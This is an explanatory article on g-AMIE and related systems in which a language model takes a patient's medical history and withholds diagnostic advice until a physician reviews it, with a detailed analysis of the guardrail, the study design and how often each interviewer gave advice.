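# AI history-taking under physician oversight, without individualised diagnostic advice

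## What is AI history-taking under physician oversight?

AI history-taking under physician oversight divides a medical consultation between a language model and a doctor. The model takes the patient's history by asking about symptoms, past illness, medicines, family and circumstances. It may not tell the patient what is wrong or what to do about it. A licensed physician then reads the result, corrects it and decides what to tell the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) reports the most direct test of this arrangement. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues built a Google research system called g-AMIE and tested it on actors playing patients.

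In one example case, Amy Zhang, 47, types that she has a burning feeling in her stomach, worse after meals, and that she has vomited twice in the past week. g-AMIE asks what eases the pain, whether her weight or bowels have changed, what medicines she takes and what illnesses run in her family. She answers that a small snack helps for a while and that she has lost two or three kilograms. She occasionally takes omeprazole, an acid-reducing drug, and she takes ibuprofen for headaches. Her father had stomach ulcers. g-AMIE summarises her answers and asks whether it has missed anything. Amy adds that her vomit looked like coffee grounds, which can mean bleeding in the stomach, and asks whether this could be cancer. g-AMIE replies that it cannot give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities, that a doctor will review the conversation, and that instructions will follow by email.

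After the chat, the software writes a note for the physician and drafts a message to Amy. The note lists peptic ulcer disease (a sore in the lining of the stomach or upper gut) as the most likely explanation and gastric cancer among the less likely ones. It also proposes a camera examination of the stomach, an acid-suppressing drug and a referral to a specialist. Amy had asked about cancer, but she could learn the software's assessment only through a doctor. The overseeing physician sees the transcript, note and draft message on one screen, may edit everything except the transcript, then either releases the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. In Amy's case, the physician added further safety information to the message.

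The note follows the SOAP format, a standard layout that the physician Lawrence Weed devised. *Subjective* holds what the patient reports. *Objective* holds measurements and examination findings, which in a text chat are little more than a temperature or blood pressure that patients take themselves. *Assessment* holds the differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms, with reasons. *Plan* sets out tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up. g-AMIE may repeat the Subjective and Objective material to the patient to check it, as it did with Amy, but it may share the Assessment and Plan only with the physician.

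### Why a history is hard to separate from a diagnosis

The purpose of taking a history is to find out what is wrong with the patient. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common belief that in some settings 60 to 80% of diagnoses come from history-taking alone, before any examination or test. Whatever the true share, an interview could not yield so many diagnoses if it only involved reading out a form.

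AI history-taking depends on choosing the right questions. Medical schools often teach students to form hypotheses early and ask questions that distinguish between them, a method known as hypothetico-deductive reasoning. After each answer, the odds of condition A against condition B equal the previous odds multiplied by how much more common that answer is among patients with A than among patients with B. For example, suppose an ulcer and gallstones look equally likely, and relief after a snack is three times as common with an ulcer (these numbers are invented). If the patient reports relief, the odds of an ulcer against gallstones go from 1:1 to 3:1. A question that both groups of patients answer alike leaves the odds unchanged.

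An interviewer needs to keep track of possible diagnoses to ask good questions. g-AMIE begins with a broad interview and drafts a differential diagnosis. It then updates that list at every turn and picks questions that could separate the conditions on it. The system forms a diagnosis throughout the interview, and the restriction on individualised diagnostic advice applies only to what it tells the patient.

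Vedadi and colleagues point out that nursing education has put more weight on covering the patient's history and experience fully, and less on testing hypotheses. An interviewer trained this way relies less on a running diagnosis, though probably nobody takes a useful history with no idea of what might be wrong. Physicians may find it especially awkward to separate history-taking from diagnosis. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025), Google's summary of the study, offers the explanation that doctors learn to tie the two together and are not used to withholding advice in a consultation. Vedadi and colleagues leave open whether being told to withhold advice also made the doctors in the study reason worse.

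### What the interviewer may not say

Vedadi and colleagues call the forbidden material individualised medical advice. Either of two things counts:

- **A diagnosis.** The clinician gives the patient a specific diagnosis that fits that person's situation, by interpreting the symptoms, medical history or test results.
- **A recommendation for management.** The clinician suggests a treatment plan, a medicine, a lifestyle change, a test, a referral or some other step that fits that person's needs and health goals.

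Advice is individualised when it applies to a particular person. Explaining that ulcers are sores in the stomach lining is general information, but telling Amy that she probably has one is a diagnosis, and telling her to stop the ibuprofen is a management recommendation, even if it is sensible. Management also includes tests and referrals, so g-AMIE had to refuse when Amy asked about further tests. Read literally, the definition would also cover sending a patient to hospital, and it makes no exception for emergencies. Many remarks in ordinary conversation are hard to classify, and medical raters do not always agree about them.

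### Why withhold advice, and why review it afterwards

Part of the reason is regulation. Diagnosis and treatment are licensed activities in health systems around the world, and Vedadi and colleagues assume that a licensed professional must stay responsible for them. Stutz and Harris are stricter, holding that a licensed professional must review and approve an individual diagnosis or treatment plan before anyone shares it with the patient. How much of this the law requires, and where, is a separate question.

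Accountability is a related reason. Someone has to answer for a wrong diagnosis, and a language model has no medical licence that could be revoked. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who are not doctors but examine and treat patients, already often see people on their own while a physician remains responsible for the care. Some workplaces also require a physician to co-sign their prescriptions, tests or referrals. g-AMIE's designers extended this requirement to all individualised advice.

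Another reason for oversight is that patients are badly placed to notice some mistakes. In Amy's interview, she had mentioned ibuprofen, a painkiller that can cause stomach ulcers, but the summary g-AMIE gave her to confirm left it out. Asked whether anything was missing, she brought up the coffee grounds but not the ibuprofen. To notice the omission, she would have had to know that ibuprofen mattered. In another of the study's cases, g-AMIE missed a pain in the upper right abdomen, where gallbladder pain tends to occur, so its note to the physician rated cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, as less likely. A patient who heard only that conclusion would have had little reason to doubt it. A physician can compare the note with the transcript, though how much this helps depends on how well they check.

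The restriction on diagnostic advice and the physician's review depend on each other. If the AI tells a patient that the trouble is probably an ulcer, the patient may act on it that evening, before a physician who disagrees can correct it the next morning. The drawback of the restriction is that the patient finishes the interview without an answer and perhaps more worried than before.

A physician could instead watch the conversation and step in when needed. Developers have tried such live supervision. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat service from the French health company Alan, in which a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. When Google's system later spoke with real patients before their clinic visits, a physician followed each chat over a video call with a shared screen, as Google Research describes, ready to intervene under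 criteria set in advance. (The system in that clinic study did offer patients possible diagnoses, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, so it did not test the restriction.)

Live supervision is safer during the conversation, but it requires a clinician's attention for every patient at the time the patient is typing, which removes much of the benefit of handing the interview to an AI. With asynchronous oversight, the physician reviews cases after the interview, at another time, and can concentrate on the decision. However, no clinician is present if something goes wrong during the interview.

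### From AMIE to g-AMIE

The original system, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), had no such restriction. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan announced it in *AMIE* in January 2024 as research on diagnostic conversation, and Tu and colleagues published the full study in *Nature* in April 2025. Its developers trained it on recorded and simulated consultations. In the simulations, copies of the model played patient, doctor, moderator and critic, and the doctor was meant to reach a differential diagnosis and a plan. In use, AMIE reviewed the information gathered, the possible diagnoses and the remaining gaps at each turn, then asked its next question. If its confidence was high enough, it told the patient the differential. It could also recommend immediate action, such as a visit to an emergency room.

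Tu and colleagues tested AMIE with a remote version of the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), which medical schools use to grade clinicians. In an OSCE, candidates see patient actors, who are trained to play a patient from a written scenario, and examiners mark the candidates against set criteria. Each scenario comes with a correct diagnosis. In this study, 20 patient actors in Canada and India played 159 scenarios. They played each one twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order and without knowing which was which. Three specialist physicians per scenario then judged both consultations.

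AMIE did better than the physicians on 30 of the specialists' 32 criteria and 25 of the actors' 26. Its differential also included the correct diagnosis more often. Longer lists could explain some of that lead, since AMIE listed up to ten conditions and the physicians averaged about five, but AMIE was ahead even when only the top diagnosis counted.

In a follow-up analysis, Tu and colleagues had AMIE produce diagnoses from the physicians' interviews as well as from its own. An automated rater found the two sets about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the physicians' own diagnoses. AMIE was thus about as good as the physicians at gathering information and better at interpreting it, which is the part of the work that g-AMIE may not share with the patient.

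These results deserve some caution. Doctors do not normally consult by live text chat, and AMIE's longer replies may have seemed more attentive. Only ten scenarios mainly described patients with no new worrying condition, though much of primary care consists of ruling out disease. In a separate test with simulated patients, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate for those with low English literacy.

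g-AMIE, in July 2025, added the restriction and the physician's review. Vedadi and colleagues built it on a newer general model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a separate check on each reply for forbidden advice. They ran another OSCE with 60 scenarios and gave the same rules to two groups of clinicians, one of early-career primary care physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. More experienced physicians reviewed everyone's work without knowing who had done the interview. g-AMIE came out ahead on most measures. Stutz and Harris warn against concluding that it is better than clinicians, since the workflow suited an AI system and none of the clinicians had trained for it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study. The broader idea has stayed on Google's agenda: Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026) describe research towards an "AI co-clinician" that would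 work under a physician's authority.

### Three things that can fail separately

Such a system has to do at least three things to work. The model must withhold advice, even when a frightened patient presses for it. The history must cover the important symptoms and record the answers correctly. The physician's review must catch errors and leave the patient with a better decision than the draft contained. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. For example, a program that answered every message with "please tell me more" would never give advice, but it would be useless to the doctor.

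In the g-AMIE study, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants withheld advice about as reliably as g-AMIE, but they asked about fewer of the red-flag symptoms, the possible signs of serious illness that examiners had listed for each scenario. Independent raters generally found that the overseeing physicians' edits improved the diagnoses in the clinicians' notes but more often worsened those in g-AMIE's. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that this could be a form of regression towards the mean, in which unusually high or low scores, which partly reflect chance, tend to be closer to the average on a second measurement.

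## How is a system built to take a history and withhold its conclusions?

g-AMIE works out a diagnosis and keeps it from the patient, rather than asking questions without ever forming one. Vedadi and colleagues separated reasoning about the case from enforcing the guardrail and divided the work among three agents, each a call to the same language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with its own instructions. A dialogue agent interviews the patient and updates a differential diagnosis as it goes. A guardrail agent checks each reply for individualised advice before the patient sees it. After the interview, a note agent writes up the case for the physician, including the diagnosis.

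### The interview

For each reply, the dialogue agent receives the conversation so far, a running summary of what the patient has reported, and a system prompt (instructions the patient does not see). The system prompt changes with each of the interview's three phases.

In the first phase, the model takes a broad history covering the main complaint, the course of the present illness, symptoms elsewhere in the body and the patient's background. Before each reply, it writes an updated summary, using chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. It then asks another question, or ends the phase if there is enough information for a first differential diagnosis or the conversation has reached a maximum number of turns.

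The second phase tests that differential. At each turn the model now updates a list of candidate diagnoses as well as the summary, and the software puts both into the system prompt to guide the next question. This phase ends when the model is highly confident in a refined diagnosis or, as in the first phase, when it reaches a turn limit.

The turn limits keep an interview from running too long, but an interview that ends because it reached a limit may not have distinguished between the leading diagnoses. The review screen, as Vedadi and colleagues describe it, has no field showing the physician whether the agent stopped because it was confident or because it ran out of turns.

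In the third phase the agent presents its summary, asks the patient to confirm or correct it, and invites any remaining questions. It closes by explaining that an overseeing physician will receive the transcript. Inviting questions encourages patients to ask for individualised diagnostic advice, which the agent is not allowed to give. Amy Zhang asked her question about cancer at this point.

At this point she also mentioned vomit that looked like coffee grounds. Vedadi and colleagues describe no route back from the third phase to the second, so if a patient first mentions a symptom while making corrections, the system may not ask the follow-up questions it would have asked earlier. The symptom still reaches the physician, because the note agent works from the whole transcript.

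Throughout the second phase, the list of probable diagnoses is included in the instructions of the same agent that writes to the patient. Including it there improves the questions most, but also makes it most likely to be revealed to the patient. The questions themselves may reveal some of it. A patient asked about black stools and a family history of stomach cancer may draw her own conclusions, even if the chat contains no advice.

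### The check on each reply

The dialogue agent's prompt already forbids individualised advice, but Vedadi and colleagues judged that this was not enough. Worried patients may press for a diagnosis or a plan, and the model may provide one because developers tune these models to be helpful. The researchers also point out that models still follow instructions imperfectly when a task is complex or nuanced, as distinguishing advice from information is.

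Every draft reply, in all three phases, therefore goes to the guardrail agent first. This agent's prompt contains the definition of individualised advice and 11 examples from earlier AMIE conversations, six without such advice and five with it. On the other labelled turns from those conversations, the check was right about 96% of the time. If the agent finds individualised advice, it rewrites the reply; otherwise the reply goes out unchanged. In an invented example, the draft "This sounds like an ulcer, so stop the ibuprofen for now" might become "I have noted the ibuprofen, and the doctor will look at your medicines." Because the patient is waiting, the designers allowed at most three attempts per turn.

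Vedadi and colleagues do not say what happens if the third attempt still contains advice. The software could send the last draft anyway, which would put speed ahead of the guardrail and could let flagged advice reach the patient. It could instead send a stock sentence saying that a doctor will answer the question, which would keep flagged advice from the patient but would sometimes read oddly. It could also call in a person, but nobody is on duty during a g-AMIE interview, unlike in the clinic study that Google Research ran under live supervision.

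It is hard to estimate how often this would happen. If each rewrite failed one time in ten (an invented figure) and the failures were independent, three in a row would happen once in every thousand flagged replies. But the failures probably aren't independent, because the same model makes each attempt under the same instructions, and a draft that it fails to fix the first time is likely to be harder than average to fix the second time.

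The limit on attempts also does not stop advice that the check misses, because that reply goes out at once. Using Gemini for both the interview and the check could be a weakness here, since it may tend to classify as harmless the same phrasings it tends to produce despite its instructions. However, checking a single reply against a definition is a much narrower task than conducting an interview, and the guardrail agent does not also have to choose the next question. If the check is too strict, it will remove harmless general information from replies and leave the patient with a string of evasions.

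### The note and the message

After the interview ends, the note agent writes in three steps. It first summarises the transcript into the Subjective and Objective sections with a single call to the model. It then writes the Assessment and Plan, which require clinical reasoning, and finally drafts the message to the patient.

The designers use constrained decoding to make the Subjective and Objective sections follow a template with named fields. A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and constrained decoding removes any candidate piece that would break the template before the model picks one. The Subjective section has to include the main complaint, past illnesses, operations, medicines, allergies and social history. For the present illness, the template also has fields for when the symptom began, where it is, how long it lasts, what it feels like, what eases or worsens it,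 whether it spreads, how it changes over time and how severe it is. Where the transcript has no answer, the model must write "N/A".

A fixed template makes gaps visible. A physician who sees "N/A" beside allergies can tell that the transcript contained no answer, whereas flowing prose might hide the omission. However, a field can still contain a false statement, and the template itself can leave out information. The published list has no separate field for family history, although Vedadi and colleagues include it in their definition of the Subjective section. Even with the template, overseeing physicians complained in interviews after the study that the Subjective section was often one long, wordy paragraph.

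To write the Assessment and Plan, the model receives the transcript again, along with the Subjective and Objective sections it has just written. The Assessment must include a step-by-step analysis of the case and the differential diagnosis, while the Plan has a looser format. Vedadi and colleagues chose this order partly because the physicians they interviewed said they also gather the facts before interpreting them. This order also guards against language models' tendency to overlook facts from the middle of a long conversation.

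The drawback is that mistakes can carry over from one step to the next. If the first step drops a symptom, the second works from a summary that lacks it. The transcript is still available to correct the omission, but the design is meant to make the model reason from the summary rather than reinterpret the raw conversation. Vedadi and colleagues do not say whether the missed abdominal pain in their gallbladder case arose this way.

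The inputs that the g-AMIE paper lists for the note agent do not include the differential diagnosis that guided the interview. The note agent seems to produce its own differential from the transcript, so the list the physician reads may differ from the one that shaped the questions. A physician who wonders why g-AMIE never asked about a particular symptom would have to guess.

The model writes the message to the patient from the transcript and the complete note. The designers set no strict template, so that the message would sound natural and sympathetic. The prompt asks for the main findings, the possible diagnoses with the reasons for them, and the next steps, in plain words. The guardrail agent removes this same content from the chat. At this stage, the physician protects the patient from a wrong diagnosis, because the physician must release the message from the clinician cockpit.

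The physician can edit the documents but cannot ask the model questions. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that this helped accuracy, since a system that writes a note and then stops has fewer chances to contradict itself or to shift its output toward what the physician seems to believe. They concede that it also made the tool less useful.

### Restricting the interviewer by prompt alone

A simpler design instructs the interviewer not to give advice and adds no second check. *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion* (Fraile Navarro and Peleg, 2026) describes an agent of this kind, built to collect 41 standard back-pain items drawn up by a US National Institutes of Health task force. The agent raises a topic such as sleep, lets the patient answer freely and fills in several items from the reply, rather than reading them out one by one. It then displays what it has recorded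 in green, amber or red, according to its level of confidence.

The restriction is one line of the prompt, "don't offer treatment advice". The line does not mention diagnoses, though Fraile Navarro and Peleg make clear elsewhere that they wanted the agent to collect data and give no medical advice.

A one-line instruction in the prompt might be enough to stop this agent from giving advice. The questionnaire fixes the questions in advance, so the agent doesn't need a differential diagnosis to choose them, and its prompt contains no list of suspected conditions that it could reveal. But GPT-5, the model behind the agent, is still capable of giving an opinion about back pain if a patient asks for one, and only the prompt prevents it. Fraile Navarro and Peleg did not measure how often the agent gave advice. They searched 40 pilot conversations with four users for questions that people might misunderstand.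 A physiotherapist and a consumer panel of eight watched a video of the agent and commented on its clarity, tone and usefulness. These checks are sensible, but they show little about how the agent would respond to a frightened patient who keeps asking what is wrong.

The pilot also revealed errors in the data. One user entered her height and weight in the wrong order, as 59 centimetres and 165 kilograms, and the agent accepted both. Fraile Navarro and Peleg suggest that ordinary program code could catch such mistakes. Code could arguably also handle much of what developers now leave to prompts.

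The prompt also worked differently from one model to the next. Fraile Navarro and Peleg wrote the early versions for GPT-4o and found that prompts that had worked on it gave unexpected results on GPT-5 or needed more tuning. With GPT-5.1 the agent became "too friendly". They advise developers to fix the exact model version and to retest after any change, including unannounced supplier updates. Their examples concern tone and output, but an instruction to withhold advice also depends on the model.

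g-AMIE has this problem too. Its designers tuned the guardrail agent's prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Google has since brought out several newer generations of Gemini. A newer model might obey the restriction more reliably. It might also phrase its advice in ways that the 11 examples do not cover. The 2025 results cannot settle which, and Google's published work on AMIE has meanwhile gone in other directions, including the simulated video consultations that Palepu and Schaekermann (2026), in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, describe.

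### Collecting a history without a diagnosis

A different approach is to give the interviewer a structured history to complete and no diagnostic task. Symptio, a prototype from the University of Žilina in Slovakia, works this way. Zaitseva, Ochotnicky and colleagues (2026) designed it for patients in a waiting room and describe it in *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* (anamnesis means medical history). One agent talks to the patient. At every turn it produces a reply and an update to a structured record, and neither is supposed to contain a diagnostic conclusion. A second agent turns the finished record into a draft in medical language for the physician.

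Symptio has no running differential to guide its questions, so it relies on checklists that clinicians already use. One covers the features of a pain, such as its site, onset and severity. Another goes through the organ systems, and a third covers background such as allergies, medicines and the last meal. The record can also include red-flag symptoms.

This design has fewer conclusions to leak than g-AMIE, and the physician starts from the patient's account instead of the software's assessment. But the physician has more work to do, because there is no draft diagnosis or plan to correct. A checklist also gives less guidance on which of twenty possible follow-up questions would best distinguish an ulcer from gallstones.

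In 87% of 100 simulated cases, Symptio's records agreed in structure with the reference records on all three checklists. Zaitseva and colleagues counted 58 errors in individual fields, rated 28 of them as medium in severity and none as high, and concluded that a physician should review every record. This comparison tests only the history, though, so an agent could pass it while giving patients advice during the interview.

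### Following a flowchart

Developers can also stop the model from choosing the questions. TriageMD, from the University of California San Diego, steers the conversation with 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association's 2011 family medical guide. The preprint *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) first described the system. According to Becker's Hospital Review, *Nature Health* published the study on 23 April 2026.

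When a 35-year-old man types that his stomach has been hurting for a few hours, for example, a retrieval agent compares his age, sex and opening sentence with the descriptions of the charts, shortlists the ten closest, and asks a language model to choose one. If no chart fits, the system advises him to seek medical attention. Otherwise it asks the chart's first question, whether he has had similar pain that comes and goes. He answers that this is the first time. A decision agent then classifies his reply as on topic, responsive to the question, negative and certain. Only a clear yes or no moves the conversation to the next box on the chart. If he is vague, the system asks him to confirm, and if he goes off topic, it repeats the question. A chat agent rewrites the text of each box in friendly language.

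The model doesn't have to form a diagnosis here, because the people who wrote the charts did the diagnostic thinking beforehand. This makes the system easy to audit, since a clinician can see which boxes a patient passed through. A clinic can also change a chart without retraining anything. However, the interview can only follow the chart's yes-or-no questions, and the system selects the chart based on the patient's first sentence.

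Becker's Hospital Review reports that the system picked the right flowchart about 84% of the time and followed its steps with more than 99% accuracy. These figures match the preprint's 84.66% and 99.10%, but they measure less than a reader might assume.

In the first test, Liu and colleagues had four language models write 2,000 opening sentences each, giving the model the name and description of the chart each sentence should lead to. The retrieval agent chose the right chart for about 80% to 91% of the sentences, depending on which model wrote them. The agent searches the same chart descriptions, so the test was probably easier than working with real patients. Many of the errors involved symptoms that tend to occur together, such as chest pain and shortness of breath.

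The second figure comes from 37,200 artificial replies to single questions. Becker's calls them simulated patient interactions, but none was a whole conversation. Liu and colleagues counted a result as acceptable unless the system confidently misread a reply or moved on without a proper answer, so asking again never counted as a mistake. That is a reasonable standard for safety, but a system can score highly on it and still interview slowly. When replies were vague but leaned towards yes or no, the system was both certain and correct only 23% of the time, and in nearly all the other cases it stayed on the question and asked for confirmation.

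Small error rates also add up over a conversation. Suppose a chart takes ten questions and the system goes wrong on 0.9% of replies, independently each time. About 91% of conversations would then contain no such error. If the system also starts on the right chart 84.66% of the time, roughly 77% of conversations would have both the right chart and no such error. Not every misreading would change the final recommendation, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that TriageMD has no way to detect or recover from a wrong chart or a wrong turn. The two tests also did not cover how faithfully the chat agent words the questions and recommendations.

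TriageMD gives its conclusion to the patient immediately, without a physician's approval. Each path through a chart ends in a recommended action, such as looking after the problem at home, making an appointment or going to an emergency department. Liu and colleagues edited the original charts, which had also suggested possible diagnoses, so that every path would end this way. Such a recommendation is individualised advice by Vedadi and colleagues' definition. A clinic could rewrite the charts to send the recommendation to a doctor first, but a recommendation to go to an emergency department would then be delayed until someone read it.

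## What counts as individualised advice, and did the tested system avoid giving it?

TriageMD's advice to go to an emergency department is easy to classify, but many remarks in an interview are not. "Have you tried sleeping with an extra pillow?" is a question, but a patient with heartburn may well try it that night. The definition that Vedadi and colleagues use does not settle whether such a question counts as individualised advice, but a program that enforces the definition must still classify every reply.

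### Three students label 1,309 turns

To build the guardrail agent, Vedadi and colleagues needed labelled examples of turns with and without individualised advice, and none existed. They took 100 conversations between patient actors and the original AMIE, which was free to give diagnoses, and asked three medical students to rate all 1,309 turns independently. The students used a five-point scale that ran from "definitely not" individualised advice, through "unclear", to "definitely". A turn could score "definitely" only if it named a possible diagnosis, a test or a treatment plan. A turn that seemed to give advice without naming any of these scored "probably".

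The students agreed 80% of the time. Vedadi and colleagues note that the disagreements depended on context and that experts often disagree when they label medical data. Still, 80% is low for a rule that software has to enforce. Many interview turns are plain questions such as "When did the pain start?", which almost anyone would label the same way, so the disagreements are probably concentrated in the turns where the rule matters most.

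The researchers calculated the final labels by averaging the ratings of the two students who agreed most often, on more than 90% of turns, and excluding the remaining student's. This made the labels more consistent but removed some of the doubt the exercise had uncovered. If the excluded student read the definition more strictly than the others, the labels do not reflect that reading.

The guardrail agent's verdicts matched the labels 95.96% of the time, excluding the 11 turns used as examples in its prompt. This figure probably overstates the agent's accuracy, because the researchers tuned the prompt on these same conversations and could keep whatever wording happened to work on them. They report no score on new conversations.

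The conversations also differed from those the agent now has to check. The original AMIE gave its diagnoses openly, which made them easy to spot. g-AMIE's dialogue agent already has instructions to avoid advice, so any advice left in its drafts is likely to be subtler.

### What 96% accuracy leaves open

Accuracy counts two kinds of mistake together. The check can let individualised advice through, which defeats the guardrail, or it can flag a harmless reply, which only makes the conversation more evasive. Vedadi and colleagues do not publish how often each mistake occurred.

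The 95.96% accuracy figure alone doesn't show whether the check was good or useless at catching advice. On roughly 1,300 turns, it means about 52 mistakes. Suppose that 65 of the 1,300 turns, or 5%, contained advice (an invented number). The check would have caught all the advice if every mistake was a false alarm, but let through 80% of it if every mistake was a miss. A check that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate on the same turns. The real share of turns with advice was probably higher, since AMIE was free to give it, and the real mistakes were probably a mixture of false alarms and misses.

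Small failure rates also add up over an interview. In another invented example, 5% of the dialogue agent's drafts contain advice and the check misses 10% of those, so each reply has a 0.5% chance of leaking advice. The labelled conversations averaged about 13 turns. Over 13 turns, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.995^13, or about 6%. If the check missed 30% of the drafts containing advice, the chance would be about 18%.

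This calculation assumes that every turn carries the same risk, independently of the others. But a question about when the pain began is very unlikely to contain advice, and the risk is probably greatest near the end of the conversation, when g-AMIE invites the patient's questions. If the advice is concentrated in a few difficult conversations, fewer patients will receive any, but each of them will receive more.

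### How the g-AMIE study worked

The g-AMIE study tested the whole process, from the interview to the physician's decision, on 60 scenarios. Vedadi and colleagues started with the conditions in the earlier AMIE study and used Gemini to match them against UK Department of Health guidance on what physician assistants should be able to diagnose or manage independently. They chose 30 conditions that the guidance expects physician assistants to handle and 30 that it does not. They also considered which conditions AMIE and the physicians had diagnosed correctly before, and favoured harder ones so that the overseeing physicians would have work to do.

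An OSCE laboratory then wrote the scenarios. Each came with a correct diagnosis, recommended next steps and a list of red-flag questions. The actors could also report readings, such as a temperature or pulse, if the interviewer asked.

An actor played each scenario three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, for a total of 180 consultations. The 20 early-career physicians had a median of 4.5 years of experience, the ten nurse practitioners had a median of eight, and the ten physician assistants had a median of six. All came from the United States.

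The clinicians worked under the same rule as g-AMIE and were to end the chat on the understanding that the diagnosis and next steps would be sent electronically. Afterwards they filled in a form that produced a SOAP note and a draft message to the patient, the same types of document that g-AMIE's software produced.

Another 20 primary care physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience and a background in supervising others, then reviewed the cases in the clinician cockpit. They did not know who had conducted each interview, and the researchers asked them to act as if responsible for the patient. A further 19 independent primary care physicians rated the transcripts, and the notes and messages from before and after the review, with the scenario's answers for comparison. They also used the students' five-point scale to judge whether the interviewer had given individualised advice at any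 point, and counted the turns that contained it.

The actors knew not to expect a diagnosis during the chat, but they followed scripts that required them to raise concerns and ask questions, including about the diagnosis. The interviewers therefore faced some pressure to answer, although this came from people who were not ill and had agreed to go without a diagnosis.

### How often each group gave advice

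Raters judged that g-AMIE and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants followed the rule against individualised advice in about nine out of ten consultations, and that the early-career physicians followed it in about seven out of ten. The counts in this table are derived from the percentages that Vedadi and colleagues report.

| Interviewer | Withheld individualised advice | "Definitely" gave it |
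|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 90.0% (54 of 60) | 0% (0 of 60) |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 91.7% (55 of 60) | 5% (3 of 60) |
| Early-career physicians | 71.7% (43 of 60) | 15% (9 of 60) |

Despite the zero, g-AMIE may still have given some advice. In six of its consultations, the rater had some doubt about whether it had kept to the rule but did not choose "definitely". When g-AMIE seemed to give advice, the raters found it in only one turn of the conversation, while some of the physicians gave advice in as many as four.

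The scale also mixes up how sure the rater is with how explicit the advice is. Suppose an interviewer tells a man with chest pain that he has nothing to worry about. That reassurance names no diagnosis, test or treatment, so on a strict reading it could score no higher than "probably", but he might stay at home because of it. An interviewer who named a routine blood test would score "definitely" and do much less harm.

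Only one rater judged each consultation, which matters because the students had often disagreed. g-AMIE's result differed from that of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants by one consultation, so a single changed rating could have made them equal. The gap of 11 consultations between g-AMIE and the physicians is harder to attribute to one rater's interpretation of the rule.

Judging a whole conversation also compounds small rating errors. A rater who wrongly flagged 1% of harmless turns (again an invented figure) would find advice in about 12% of 13-turn conversations that contained none. Raters can also miss advice, so g-AMIE's true failure rate could be above or below 10%. And 60 consultations are too few to rule out rare cases of explicit advice.

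Vedadi and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the transcripts, and its ratings favoured g-AMIE more strongly than the human raters' did. This adds little evidence because the same model had already checked every g-AMIE reply for advice before the patient saw it, so most of the advice it could detect was presumably already gone.

The clinicians are also a weak comparison. None of them had practised the rule, and they had to catch their own mistakes before sending a message, whereas g-AMIE had a guardrail agent to check its replies. A fairer test would have given the clinicians practice, or a colleague to read each reply. The results suggest that the rule is hard to follow without preparation, even for people who understand it, but they provide little evidence of how trained staff would perform.

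### Borderline cases

The remarks themselves help explain some of the disagreement. When a patient in one scenario gave g-AMIE a blood pressure reading, it answered, "It would be helpful to get a more detailed log of your readings", and added that "for now, that's fine".

This could count as history-taking, because g-AMIE asked for more data and accepted that the patient didn't have it yet. But measuring blood pressure at home is also a kind of test, and g-AMIE suggested it to this particular patient. The ending is arguably the bigger problem, because a patient could easily take it to mean that the blood pressure was fine, which would be an interpretation of a test result. g-AMIE probably meant that the answer was good enough to continue with. The rater did not class the exchange as "definitely" advice.

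In another case, a patient who had miscarried already had a pathology report describing the pregnancy as a "complete mole", a term she did not understand. The nurse practitioner explained that in a molar pregnancy tissue grows out of control, that such a pregnancy is never viable and that it can be associated with cancer. The nurse practitioner also told her that an obstetrician-gynaecologist should be looking after her and that someone should be monitoring her pregnancy hormone level.

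The pathologist made the diagnosis, and most of the explanation would apply to anyone with the same result. It would have been unkind not to explain the phrase to her. But the remark about hormone levels recommends a specific test for her. Recommending a named test tailored to one patient seems to fit the scale's wording for "definitely", yet the rater did not choose that rating. Perhaps the rater thought that her existing doctors would already have arranged the monitoring.

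Vedadi and colleagues regard a third remark as a clear violation. A patient had asked about the dose of her epilepsy medicine during pregnancy, and the physician ended the chat with "i will order blood work", explaining that it mattered for adjusting the dose. This broke the rule because the physician named a test and a reason for it before the overseeing physician had seen the case. It may well have been good medicine, though. An ordinary doctor would be expected to say something like it, and hearing it probably helped the patient.

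The published transcripts contain other remarks of this sort. A nurse practitioner or physician assistant told Amy Zhang, the patient with stomach pain, that "we need to do a few additional tests to figure out the diagnosis". The clinician recommended tests without naming any, so the remark could score at most "probably", and it told her very little that she would not have guessed.

*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health agents that talk to patients, sets different limits on advice. Its scoring criteria forbid definitive diagnoses but allow guidance fitted to the patient if the agent presents it as education. An agent may tell a patient what "your provider may recommend", or describe a common consideration for people on warfarin, a blood thinner. It may not tell the patient to stop or replace a medicine, and it should tell them to check with their provider before acting.

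Under g-AMIE's definition, the softer wording should make no difference. If Amy's interviewer had said that her doctor might recommend stopping ibuprofen, she would have received a recommendation specific to her case, and she might well have stopped taking it that day. The looser rule has the advantage of giving patients useful information sooner. But an agent that meets it could still break g-AMIE's rule several times in one conversation, so a high score on one test does not imply a high score on the other.

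*Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (2026) sets a stricter limit for models that explain a medical report to a patient. The model may use general medical knowledge to clarify the findings, but it loses marks for adding treatment advice, further tests or follow-up plans that the case materials do not support. By this standard, the nurse practitioner could explain what a molar pregnancy is, but would lose marks for the advice about hormone levels unless the case materials supported it.

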